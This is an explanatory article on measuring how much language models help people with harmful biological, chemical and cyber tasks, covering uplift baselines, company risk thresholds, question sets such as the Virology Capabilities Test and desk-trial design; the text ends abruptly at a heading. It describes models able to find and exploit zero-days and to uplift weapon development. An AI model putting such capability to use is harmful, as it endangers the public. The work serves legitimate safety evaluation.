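# How much language models help with known and with new methods of causing harm, and how to test the difference

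## What uplift is and why the kind of method matters

In AI safety, *uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model's help than a similar person does without it. People mostly use the word when asking whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, makes it easier for someone to cause harm, for example by producing a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that build the strongest models test for uplift before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

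How much a model helps depends partly on which method the person is trying to use. Textbooks have covered some harmful methods for decades. Those methods appear many times in a model's training data, but anyone can also read about them in a library. Other methods appeared in a specialist journal last year, or have never been described anywhere. It is far from obvious which kind a model helps with more, because a fluent explanation of an old method may add almost nothing to what the textbooks already provide, while even a shaky explanation of a new one may be the only help available.

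### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Suppose 200 people with similar training attempt the same harmless laboratory exercise. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may use the internet and a model. If 30 people in the first group and 45 in the second succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Whatever the comparison group may use is the *baseline*, which here is the internet alone. If the organisers run the exercise again and give the comparison group last year's model as well, perhaps 43 of that group succeed. If the other group's result stays at 45, the uplift falls to 2 points even though the new model is the same, so an uplift figure means almost nothing unless its baseline is reported with it.

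*Marginal risk* is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it. Suppose the exercise represents a harmful task that ten people a year would attempt, and each success does $1 million of damage. With the internet alone, about three succeed, causing $3 million of damage a year. With the model, an average of 4.5 succeed, causing $4.5 million, so the marginal risk is $1.5 million a year. But if the model's existence also persuades ten more people to try, the expected damage rises to $9 million and the marginal risk to $6 million, although the uplift for each person is still 15 percentage points.

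A model could answer every written question about the exercise correctly and still provide no uplift. If an ordinary lab manual contains the same steps, the comparison group finds it in ten minutes, and the 70 people who fail do so because they have never held a pipette, then the group with the model will fail at the same rate.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) argues that evaluators should measure a model's risk as an improvement over existing resources. Earlier work had already shown that people could get models to produce information about biological threats, but OpenAI argued that this didn't establish how much risk models add, since the internet holds plenty of such information too. In its trial, biology experts and students did written tasks with or without GPT-4. When OpenAI staff reviewed the participants' queries, they found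 that detailed protocols had been easier to find than they expected.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, builds a baseline into the scale it uses for red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker and try to get harmful help from a model. Its experts rate the uplift from 0 to 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines 0 as no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 as rare insights of the sort a world-leading expert could give. A model that recited a textbook perfectly could therefore score 0. But these ratings are expert opinion, and with no comparison group working without the model, a rating of 2 is weaker evidence than the 15 points in the example above.

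The companies also use "marginal risk" in a sense of their own, which includes competitors' models in the baseline. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) defines it as the risk that Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a section under the same name on what to do if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If two companies release equally helpful models in the same month, each can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the two together may have added a great deal of risk. Anthropic guards against this by also estimating an "absolute" risk, the level that would result if every developer had models and practices like its own.

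### Established, recent and unpublished methods

An *established method* is one that textbooks and many independent sources have long described. A *recent method* is one that appears only in the newer specialist literature. Established and recent methods together are *known methods*. An *unpublished method* is a method or agent that appears in no source the model or its user could have read.

In computer security, guessing weak passwords is an established method. An attack technique that researchers presented at a conference last spring is recent. A flaw that nobody has reported yet is unpublished. Security people call it a zero-day, because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it.

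A great deal has been written about established methods, and both models and people can learn from it. A model mostly adds convenience. It can put scattered steps in order, answer repeated follow-up questions, and suggest why an attempt went wrong. This may help a beginner a lot or very little, depending on where beginners fail.

The model will probably give worse answers about a recent method. Its training data may include only two or three papers on the subject, or none if they came out after the data ended (June 2026 for Mythos 5.1), although a model with web access can look for them. But the comparison group is worse off too, since it has no textbook chapter or beginner's guide, so a mediocre explanation of a difficult paper can help more than a flawless explanation of an easy textbook.

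Nobody can look up an unpublished method, so whatever the model contributes has to come from reasoning. Here the user's own ability probably matters most, because a weak idea from a model is dangerous only if the user can tell it from a good one or repair it. These arguments lead to conflicting predictions, and only trials can show which are correct.

The word "novel" is confusing because people use it for both recent and unpublished methods, and sometimes for things other than methods. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, graders scored "innovation", and a participant could earn credit for a solution that the grading rubric had not anticipated, even if somebody had already published it. In OpenAI's biological thresholds, the word describes the threat, so a new agent counts as novel even if the techniques behind it are old. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts operations that use new zero-days as novel. The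 flaw is new in those cases, but the way of exploiting it may be taught in standard courses. Somebody who reads that a model "helps with novel threats" should therefore check whether the method, the agent or the flaw was new.

### Wider access and new threats

The three classes refine an older distinction. In its January 2024 study, OpenAI wrote that general-purpose AI could affect the creation of biological threats in two main ways, by increasing access and by increasing novelty, citing Nelson and Rose (2023) and Sandbrink (2023). Increasing access lets more people do what a few already could, while increasing novelty lets somebody do what nobody could before.

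The study dealt with access and set novelty aside because, OpenAI explained, current systems were best at synthesising existing text, so wider access to information about known threats was the most immediate risk. The gains it found were small and not statistically significant. That was a sensible view of GPT-4, but it is now out of date. By April 2025 OpenAI was describing itself as close to having systems that can do new science. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its newest models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Success in theoretical physics does not automatically carry over to work with living material, but the claim that these systems only rearrange existing text is no longer a good reason to leave novelty untested.

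The distinction is also too coarse for some purposes. Wider access to known threats includes both a beginner who gets a method found in every textbook and one who gets a method from last year's specialist literature. If models help the second beginner much more than the first, a study that pools the two cases won't show the difference.

### What the company thresholds cover

Both companies distinguish between known and new methods in the thresholds at which they tighten their safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8 has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards.

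A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and to use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic explains that, with such a model, a well-resourced team could take a new agent from design to use without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, as it would have to do with only the best AI models of 2023. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists number in the hundreds, and the weapon could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

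In Anthropic's February 2026 report, the CB-2 threshold described moderately resourced actors, including expert-backed teams, who develop weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold on May 26, in its words "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic regards the revision as a clarification, not a substantive change.

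That description seems generous. The required level of damage fell from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, and the team is now assumed to have more resources. The model must also now substitute for a specialist, whereas the earlier wording was about assisting a team. This last change matters most here, because a model can considerably improve a team's chances without replacing the rare specialist. Anthropic judged Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, to be below CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It would have been harder to place that model below a threshold based on uplift.

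OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A model at Critical creates a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough extra help to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the most serious class used by the CDC, the US public health agency. The second is that it can, when connected to the right equipment, complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel" threat with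 no human involved. Regulated threats are known ones, so a model could reach Critical without producing anything new.

For the High threshold, OpenAI measures the extra help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. All the help that chatbots have given since then therefore counts towards the threshold, so a new model can rate High even if it adds nothing to what last year's model could do. A trial with today's internet as the baseline measures something narrower, because search results now include AI-written answers. The baseline for CB-2 is 2023, according to its footnote, and the wording of CB-1 gives no year.

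The thresholds for cybersecurity are different, and neither depends on the user's skill. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Under OpenAI's September 2026 wording, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish when given only a general goal. Newly discovered vulnerabilities are often unreported, so High already includes some threats that aren't publicly known. The rule of thumb that High is for known threats and Critical for new ones therefore fits computer security poorly, though it works tolerably in biology.

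### Two cells out of four

The biological thresholds describe both a user and a method. Laid out in a table with two kinds of user and two kinds of method, they look like this:

| | Known method | Novel method |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | CB-1, High | no threshold |
| **Expert** | no threshold | CB-2, Critical (first condition) |

The well-resourced team in CB-2 belongs in the expert row because it includes people with doctorates, even though it lacks the rare specialist. The second condition for Critical does not fit in the table because it can be met without a user.

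Both the user and the method change from CB-1 to CB-2, or from High to Critical, so the difference between the two ratings is hard to interpret. Suppose a model raises novices' success with known methods by 20 points and experts' success with novel methods by 2. The model may be poor at anything new, in which case experts might gain 20 points on known methods and novices would gain next to nothing on novel ones. Or experts may have little use for the model with any method, in which case novices might gain 20 points on novel methods too. Both explanations fit the same two results, but they lead to opposite advice, because the newness of a method offers some protection only under the first.

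The companies could fairly reply that a threshold is there to trigger safeguards, and that for this purpose they have picked the right cases: novices using known weapons and experts developing new ones. There are a great many novices and known weapons are bad enough, while experts are far fewer but could create a much worse agent. OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks by non-state groups and Critical with millions of deaths, so it requires safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical. This is a reasonable way to decide when to restrict a model. But a result between the two thresholds should not be read as a finding that the model helps with old methods and fails with new ones.

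Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have looked at both empty cells, but neither company has set a threshold for either one. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, 50 biologists with PhDs worked on known threats, which is the lower left cell. Anthropic addressed the upper right cell in one sentence of its February report, where it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not give novices enough assistance to develop novel weapons.

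### Where the newest models stand

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Later that year, it decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had done with ChatGPT agent.

Anthropic treats its recent top models as past CB-1 and short of CB-2. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. It gave Mythos 5.1 that status because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that had already received it as a precaution. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing weak new ideas and poor strategic judgment among other failings, but still applied its expanded biology safeguards. An upgraded version,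 Mythos 5.2, followed on November 9.

OpenAI's models have gone further in computer security. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, introduced OpenAI's first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and work out new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Its successors released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also rated Critical for cybersecurity and are rated High in biology and chemistry, according to passages from their system card quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In one passage, OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for crossing another Critical threshold, which Mowshowitz takes to be the biological one. He doubts that the new models have reached it but isn't confident that they haven't.

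## How to sort methods and test what a model knows about each

The easiest way to test whether a method's newness offers any protection is to ask a model questions about old and new methods and compare its scores. This takes no volunteers or laboratory, and a tester can repeat it within days of a model's release. The scores show whether the model can provide useful information about either kind of method, but they don't measure uplift.

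### Sorting the methods

The tester lists and sorts the methods before writing any questions, preferably choosing harmless methods that require the same skills as dangerous ones. Someone who has already seen the model's answers will be tempted to put difficult cases in whichever category best fits the result they expect.

For each method, the tester first records when someone first published a description complete enough to follow. Preprints and patents count, but press releases don't. Using an old method to make a new product doesn't change the method's date. Any dividing line between old and new methods will be arbitrary, so it is safer to leave a gap between the two classes. The tester might treat methods more than 20 years old as candidates for the established class and methods from the last five years as candidates for the recent one, and drop the rest.

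Age alone isn't enough to sort methods, because some old ones appeared once in an obscure journal and never again. The tester therefore also counts independent descriptions, meaning accounts by people who used the method themselves. An old method with only two of these is neither established nor recent and is best left out. A separate count of all mentions, including copies, is also useful because a model learns from copies too.

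In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a fact appears in training data by counting documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counts of documents with only one of the two didn't predict whether a model would get the rarest questions right. So to estimate how well documented a step is, a tester should search for the method's name together with that step. The count will still be rough, since only about 60% of the 300 matches that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand contained relevant information.

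Companies rarely disclose their training data, but an open collection of text is a fair substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared five open collections and found that questions with many relevant documents in one tended to have many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used an open collection this way for medicine, counting how often the titles of medical reviews appear in the public training data of the model OLMo 2.

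Next, the tester notes whether anyone sells the method as a kit or performs it as a service. A common dye test for the amount of protein in a sample dates from 1976, and students today usually buy the reagent ready mixed, with instructions. A kit replaces much of the knowledge a person would otherwise need, so a model has less to add. It can also reduce the detail in published descriptions of the method, because scientists who use a kit tend to write only that they followed the manufacturer's instructions. Comparing a recent method that comes as a kit with an old one that doesn't would therefore mix the effect of the method's age with the effect of the kit.

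The last step, after the questions are written, is to rate their difficulty. For each question, two or more experts estimate what share of people with a given training could answer it from a given set of sources. The experts will often recognise that a method is new, so the tester can't hide its age from them, but the tester doesn't need to tell them that the study compares old methods with new ones. If they knew, an expert who expects models to fail at new methods might unintentionally rate questions about them as harder.

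### Separating age from difficulty

Questions about rare facts can be easier than questions about common ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is where models did worst. The researchers guess that questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and to come with shorter texts.

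The way people write tests also distorts the results. Designers of the harder biology tests try to avoid questions that a web search can answer. For a well-known method, this may leave only questions about unusual cases, while simple questions about a recent method are still allowed. A model can then score well on recent methods just because those questions are easier.

The remedy is to pair each question about a recent method with one about an established method that serves a similar purpose. Both questions have the same format and difficulty rating, and either both methods come as kits or neither does. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, came close to this design in medicine. They collected successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, found 721 differences between a newer version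 and an older one, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. By changing only the year in the question, they could ask for either the current recommendation or the one it replaced.

The *knowledge gap* is the model's score on recent methods minus its score on established ones, with the questions matched for difficulty. For *n* pairs it is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - e_i)$$

where *r* is the score on the recent question in each pair and *e* is the score on the established one. A positive gap means that the model knows recent methods better.

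Matching reverses the result in this invented case. A tester has 100 questions of each kind, but most of the established ones are hard and most of the recent ones are easy.

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Established methods** | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58% |
| **Recent methods** | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72% |

The model does worse on recent methods at both levels of difficulty, but the raw gap is 72 − 58, or +14 points, so the tester might report that it is better at them. The tester can instead form 20 easy pairs and 20 hard ones, drawing at random from the larger groups. On those 40 pairs, the model should get about 28 established questions right (18 easy, 10 hard) and 24 recent ones (16 easy, 8 hard). That is 70% against 60%, a knowledge gap of −10 points.

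But forty pairs are too few to establish this. At these success rates, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points, so the true gap could easily be zero. With 300 pairs, the margin shrinks to about 7 points.

Matching also depends on accurate ratings. If raters overestimate the difficulty of unfamiliar methods, they will pair recent questions with established ones that are actually harder, and the measured gap will be too large. Showing raters the source text for every question should reduce this error.

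### What studies of rare and recent facts show

There are decent reasons to expect a positive gap. Many recent papers are free to read online and have long supplements that give every step, whereas a paper from the 1970s may be a paywalled scan that covers the procedure in a paragraph. Supervisors also passed much of the older know-how to students without writing it down. However, training data contains little about recent methods and nothing published after its cutoff date, which makes a positive gap less likely.

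Repetition is the best tested of these explanations. Kandpal and colleagues found that the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions from a training collection, and trained a smaller model on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on the whole collection on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion.

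They also extrapolated the trend and concluded that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rarest facts. That looks far too pessimistic now that models correctly answer more than half the questions on a test of biology known only to a few specialists. But models may well still do worse on rarer facts, and studies of newer models suggest that they do.

Vladika and colleagues turned 16,501 medical reviews published between 2000 and early 2024 into questions. The models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before, and the older reviews also appeared more often in OLMo 2's training data. The models' training data ran to 2023, so its end date can't explain most of this difference. But the study didn't match the years for difficulty, and newer reviews may reach conclusions that are harder to guess. Guan and colleagues found a similar decline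 in models up to GPT-5. Accuracy on current guidelines fell steadily as the guidelines got newer, without a sharp drop where the training data ended. Both groups suspect that models do better on older material because it is repeated more often in their training data.

Another of their results suggests that models don't always know older information better. When they asked for a recommendation that a newer guideline had replaced, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it was for the current one. The format may explain some of this gap, because the model has to remember which version belonged to which year. Still, a tester should note whether people continue to use each established method, because models may recall a technique badly if the field abandoned it in 1990, even if many old books describe it.

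Models' accuracy drops more abruptly after their training cut-off on news than on medicine. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on claims from after its training data ended. The medical results are probably the better guide to new laboratory methods, because those usually build on older ones, while nobody can work out a news event from earlier documents.

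The date a model's training data ends is less certain than companies' documentation suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the point where the answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this was September 2023, although OpenAI gives the cut-off as July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse at two points, February 2023 and December 2024. Asking the model is also unreliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023 as its cut-off but answered well about events until late 2024. A method published in the year before an official cut-off may therefore be almost as unfamiliar to a model as one published after it, so a tester should measure the cut-off instead of copying it from the documentation.

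Developers can also deliberately keep a model from learning about a topic. The makers of Evo 2, a model that learns from genetic code instead of text, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, the model then did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. This agrees with the deletion experiment, but it is little evidence of whether filtering affects a chatbot's knowledge of old and recent methods differently. If a company's filter catches well-known dangers more reliably than new ones, the knowledge gap on hazardous topics could be positive even if the gap on harmless stand-ins is negative.

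The reasons to expect a positive gap have had much less attention. No published study appears to have tested whether models can recall more about recent methods because today's papers are longer and freely available. A fairly easy test would compare recent methods whose papers are free to read with equally well-known ones behind a paywall. For now, the evidence favours a negative gap in what models can recall, but it comes from trivia and medicine, and nobody has shown that the gap exists for laboratory methods.

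### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most informative test of unwritten know-how is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. They developed it with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), and many of the 322 questions came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments. The questions cover practical work, such as growing cells and finding out why an experiment failed. They involve methods that could be used for good or harm, but exclude general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

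A typical question describes a laboratory situation, often with a picture, and asks which of several factors matter. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses a format in which each question has 4 to 10 statements and the model must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

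The experts who provided the human baseline answered questions they hadn't written or reviewed, each in their own speciality. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, while novices with only the internet later scored about 5%.

The experts' average of 22% in their own field is low partly because a question counts as right only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right only about 26% of the time. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, the experts' 22% would correspond to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and a model's 61% to about 92%. All-or-nothing marking would then turn a lead of 14 points into one of 39, and it would widen a knowledge gap in the same way.

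Models outscored the experts before the test came out and have kept improving. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. A year later, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, gives the highest of these scores, about 61%, against an expert baseline that SecureBio now puts at 21.6%.

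Small differences between these numbers mean little. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the new version (59% to 55%) but lower on the old one (56% to 59%). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. A knowledge gap of three or four points would be no more convincing unless it appeared on both versions.

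These scores weaken the argument that models can't know what older scientists never wrote down. Much of that know-how must be online somewhere, or else models can work it out from what is online. However, any question with an answer key is about something an expert could put into words. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that written tests generally miss hands-on skill. Cai, writing for SecureBio in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, acknowledges that the VCT also measures only a single exchange. A person with a failing experiment would ask follow-up questions.

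The published scores don't show whether a model knows older methods better than recent ones. Anthropic treats the VCT as evidence about known weapons and uses it in judging CB-1, but nobody has reported which questions depend on decades-old techniques and which on recent ones. A model that scores 61% could therefore be much better at either kind.

### Other question sets

SecureBio has built two companion tests with the same design. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with selected pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the routine test and 64.7% on the pathogen test. Experts found the two about equally hard, averaging 32.5% and 31.0%, according to Zhang and colleagues.

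This comparison suggests that models aren't always weakest on specialist material, but the difference of 8 or 9 points doesn't establish a positive knowledge gap. The tests cover different subjects, and a question about a dangerous pathogen may involve a very old technique. Experts also often take only part of one of these tests, so similar averages don't prove equal difficulty.

World Class Biology, a third companion test, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Graders mark the written answers against lists of points that must or must not appear, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. The knowledge tested is rare but not necessarily new, since some of it may be 40 years old.

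The older public sets are easier and less relevant. The biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions that Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. WMDP's designers wanted to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models. By April 2025, OpenAI's o1 had reached about 87% on WMDP, against 60% for experts. LAB-Bench tests whether a model could be a useful research assistant. Its ProtocolQA section asks the model to find errors that the designers put into published protocols. On ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% and experts 79%, but Ho and Berg object that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. On BioLP-bench, a harder test of laboratory protocols, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%.

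By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. A saturated test is nearly useless for measuring the gap between what a model knows about established methods and about recent ones. If a model gets 97% on established methods and 96% on recent ones, the questions may have been too easy to reveal a larger gap.

Newer question sets leave more room for scores to rise. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre, has 600 chemistry questions with both good and bad uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026 that the best of roughly 30 models scored about 67%. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues offer 750 tasks that experts wrote to resemble real research. They criticise most biology benchmarks for being narrow and testing only knowledge. This is a fair criticism of those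 benchmarks as measures of usefulness, but narrow questions are easier to date and to match.

None of these sets appears to have published scores broken down by the age of the method. In medicine, by contrast, both Vladika and colleagues and Guan and colleagues reported accuracy year by year.

### Re-scoring an existing set by age

An organisation that holds both the questions and the models' past answers could fill this gap with a few weeks of expert time, without writing a new test.

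Two people working separately would name the method each answer depends on. They would set aside questions that depend on no particular method, or on both an old and a new one. For the rest, they would record the date, the independent descriptions and the kits, as above, and other experts would rate the difficulty. The share of experts who originally got each question right is a useful second measure of difficulty, but it can't replace the ratings, because experts may know older methods better too. After matching the questions, the organisation could calculate the gap for every model it had already tested, without rerunning them.

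SecureBio is well placed to try this because its public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, all tested with identical settings. It could track whether the gap is closing, and publish the gap and the number of pairs without revealing any questions. The main obstacle is having too few questions. Even if the VCT's 322 questions divided evenly and matched perfectly, they would make only 161 pairs, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. Pooling the VCT with its two companion tests would help, as long as each pair came from the same test.

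Outsiders could begin with ProtocolQA, whose source protocols are public. But models score high on it, so a gap would be hard to detect, and some models have probably seen the questions.

### How the measurement goes wrong

If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, the model's score reflects memory of the test. This may have happened with the public sets. During the study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, posted in full online. The effect on the knowledge gap could be large, because questions about established methods have had more time to appear in exam collections and study guides. That would make a model look worse at recent methods than it is.

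Keeping the questions private is the best protection against memorisation, and DualChem's questions are private for this reason. A tester who has only public questions can change a detail in each one so that the right answer changes too. If scores then fall much further on established methods than on recent ones, memorisation is the likely reason. SecureBio has made a version of the VCT that is harder to solve by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts don't seem to explain much of that model's score.

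Refusals also distort the results, because a model that declines to answer a question scores zero on it, as if it knew nothing. For example, a model might know the answers to 60% of the questions in each class but refuse 30% of the established ones, which it recognises as dangerous, and only 10% of the recent ones. It would then score 42% on the established questions and 54% on the recent ones, a gap of +12 points, even though it knows both classes equally well.

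Answering "I don't know" can also lower a model's score. When Guan and colleagues offered it as an option, GPT-4o chose it for 37% of questions and scored 45% overall, although it was right on 71% of the questions it did answer. GPT-4.1 never chose the option and scored 71% overall.

Leaving refusals out, as SecureBio does in its corrected scores, keeps them from counting as wrong answers, but the score then depends on which questions the model refuses. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test and did better than GPT-5.5 on the remainder, but this is weak evidence that it knows more, because the remaining questions may have been the easiest. Anthropic avoids most of this problem by running such tests on a version of the model without safety training, although even that version occasionally refused. Testers outside the companies seldom have access to such a version. They should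 use harmless stand-ins, drop both questions in a pair when the model refuses either, and report the refusal rate for each class next to the gap.

Web search helps a model more with some material than with other material. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of search tools, its accuracy rose by 6 points on current guidelines and by 14 on superseded ones, which shrank the gap between the two from 42 points to 33. So if one model in a comparison can search and another can't, search may account for a difference between their knowledge gaps. The tester should run every model twice, once without search and once with the same search tool for all models. The first run measures what the model has learned. The second is closer to what a user would get, and it lets the model look up methods published after its training data ended.

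## How to choose the comparison: trials at a desk

A model's score on a question set measures what the model can offer. To find out how much of that reaches users, and how much they could have got elsewhere, testers have to give the same tasks to people with and without the model. The cheapest way to do this is a desk trial, in which participants spend hours or days answering hard questions or writing a plan, and experts grade the results. Nobody does laboratory work, so these trials miss whatever would go wrong in the lab.

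Organisers of desk trials have let comparison groups use very different resources, and this choice can change the result as much as the model does.

### Five baselines

Suppose novices with a new model and internet access succeed at 60% of tasks based on established methods and at 40% of equally difficult tasks based on recent ones. The table gives invented results for five comparison groups, all with internet access. The *uplift gap* is the uplift on recent methods minus the uplift on established ones.

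| What the comparison group has | Success, established | Success, recent | Uplift, established | Uplift, recent | Uplift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 50% | 10% | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Internet with AI summaries | 54% | 22% | 6 | 18 | +12 |
| Last year's model | 58% | 30% | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| A free downloadable model | 56% | 20% | 4 | 20 | +16 |
| The key paper, given to both groups | 56% | 37% | 6 | 8 | +2 |

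In the last row, the group with the model also gets the paper, which raises its success rates to 62% and 45%. The new model is the same throughout, but the uplift gap ranges from 2 to 20 points. A real trial might produce quite different numbers, but there are reasons to expect a similar pattern.

The usual baseline is the internet without AI. Anthropic chose it for its planning trials on the grounds that a model's usefulness should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative. That was a good reason to choose it in 2023, but a free chatbot is now about as easy to reach as a search engine, so the same reasoning favours a baseline that includes one. The internet without AI is still the right choice for a tester who wants to know what language models as a whole have added.

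AI summaries at the top of search results probably help the comparison group more with recent methods than with established ones. For an established method, the summary mostly repeats what the first few links explain. For a recent one, it may paraphrase a specialist paper that a novice wouldn't have recognised as relevant. Most organisers have therefore kept AI out of the comparison group's searches. OpenAI told its participants that using any generative AI, including the kind built into search engines, would disqualify them. Zhang and colleagues had theirs search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. The organisers of the laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) blocked language models on both the laptops and the network.

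Blocking matters because control participants who secretly use a chatbot reduce the measured uplift. People are most likely to cheat when they search and find nothing useful, so cheating would probably hide more of the uplift on recent methods than on established ones. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of the models on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They thought such use was unlikely because most of the people doing the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay, with no bonus for good answers.

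A trial that uses an older model as the baseline measures what the new release adds. The uplift on established methods should be small, because the older model's training data covered them too. The uplift on recent methods depends on whether they appeared before that data ended. If a method appeared later and the older model can't search the web, its users are hardly better off than people with the internet alone.

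A downloadable model is a natural baseline for decisions about releasing a new one. Its developer can't take it back once people have copies, so restricting the new model can only prevent harm beyond what the downloadable one already makes possible. But this baseline keeps changing, and Reflection's trial, described below, illustrates the problem this causes.

If everyone in the trial gets the key paper, they no longer have to find the method, but they still have to understand and apply it. This changes little for an established method, since a quick search turns up something just as good. For a recent method, the paper may be most of what the comparison group would otherwise lack.

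Different questions need different baselines. A trial can compare people using the new model with two other groups, one using the internet without AI and the other using an older or downloadable model. This design can measure both the total effect of language models and the part that comes from the new model. It needs more participants, but its results are much more informative than a single uplift figure.

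### The first two trials

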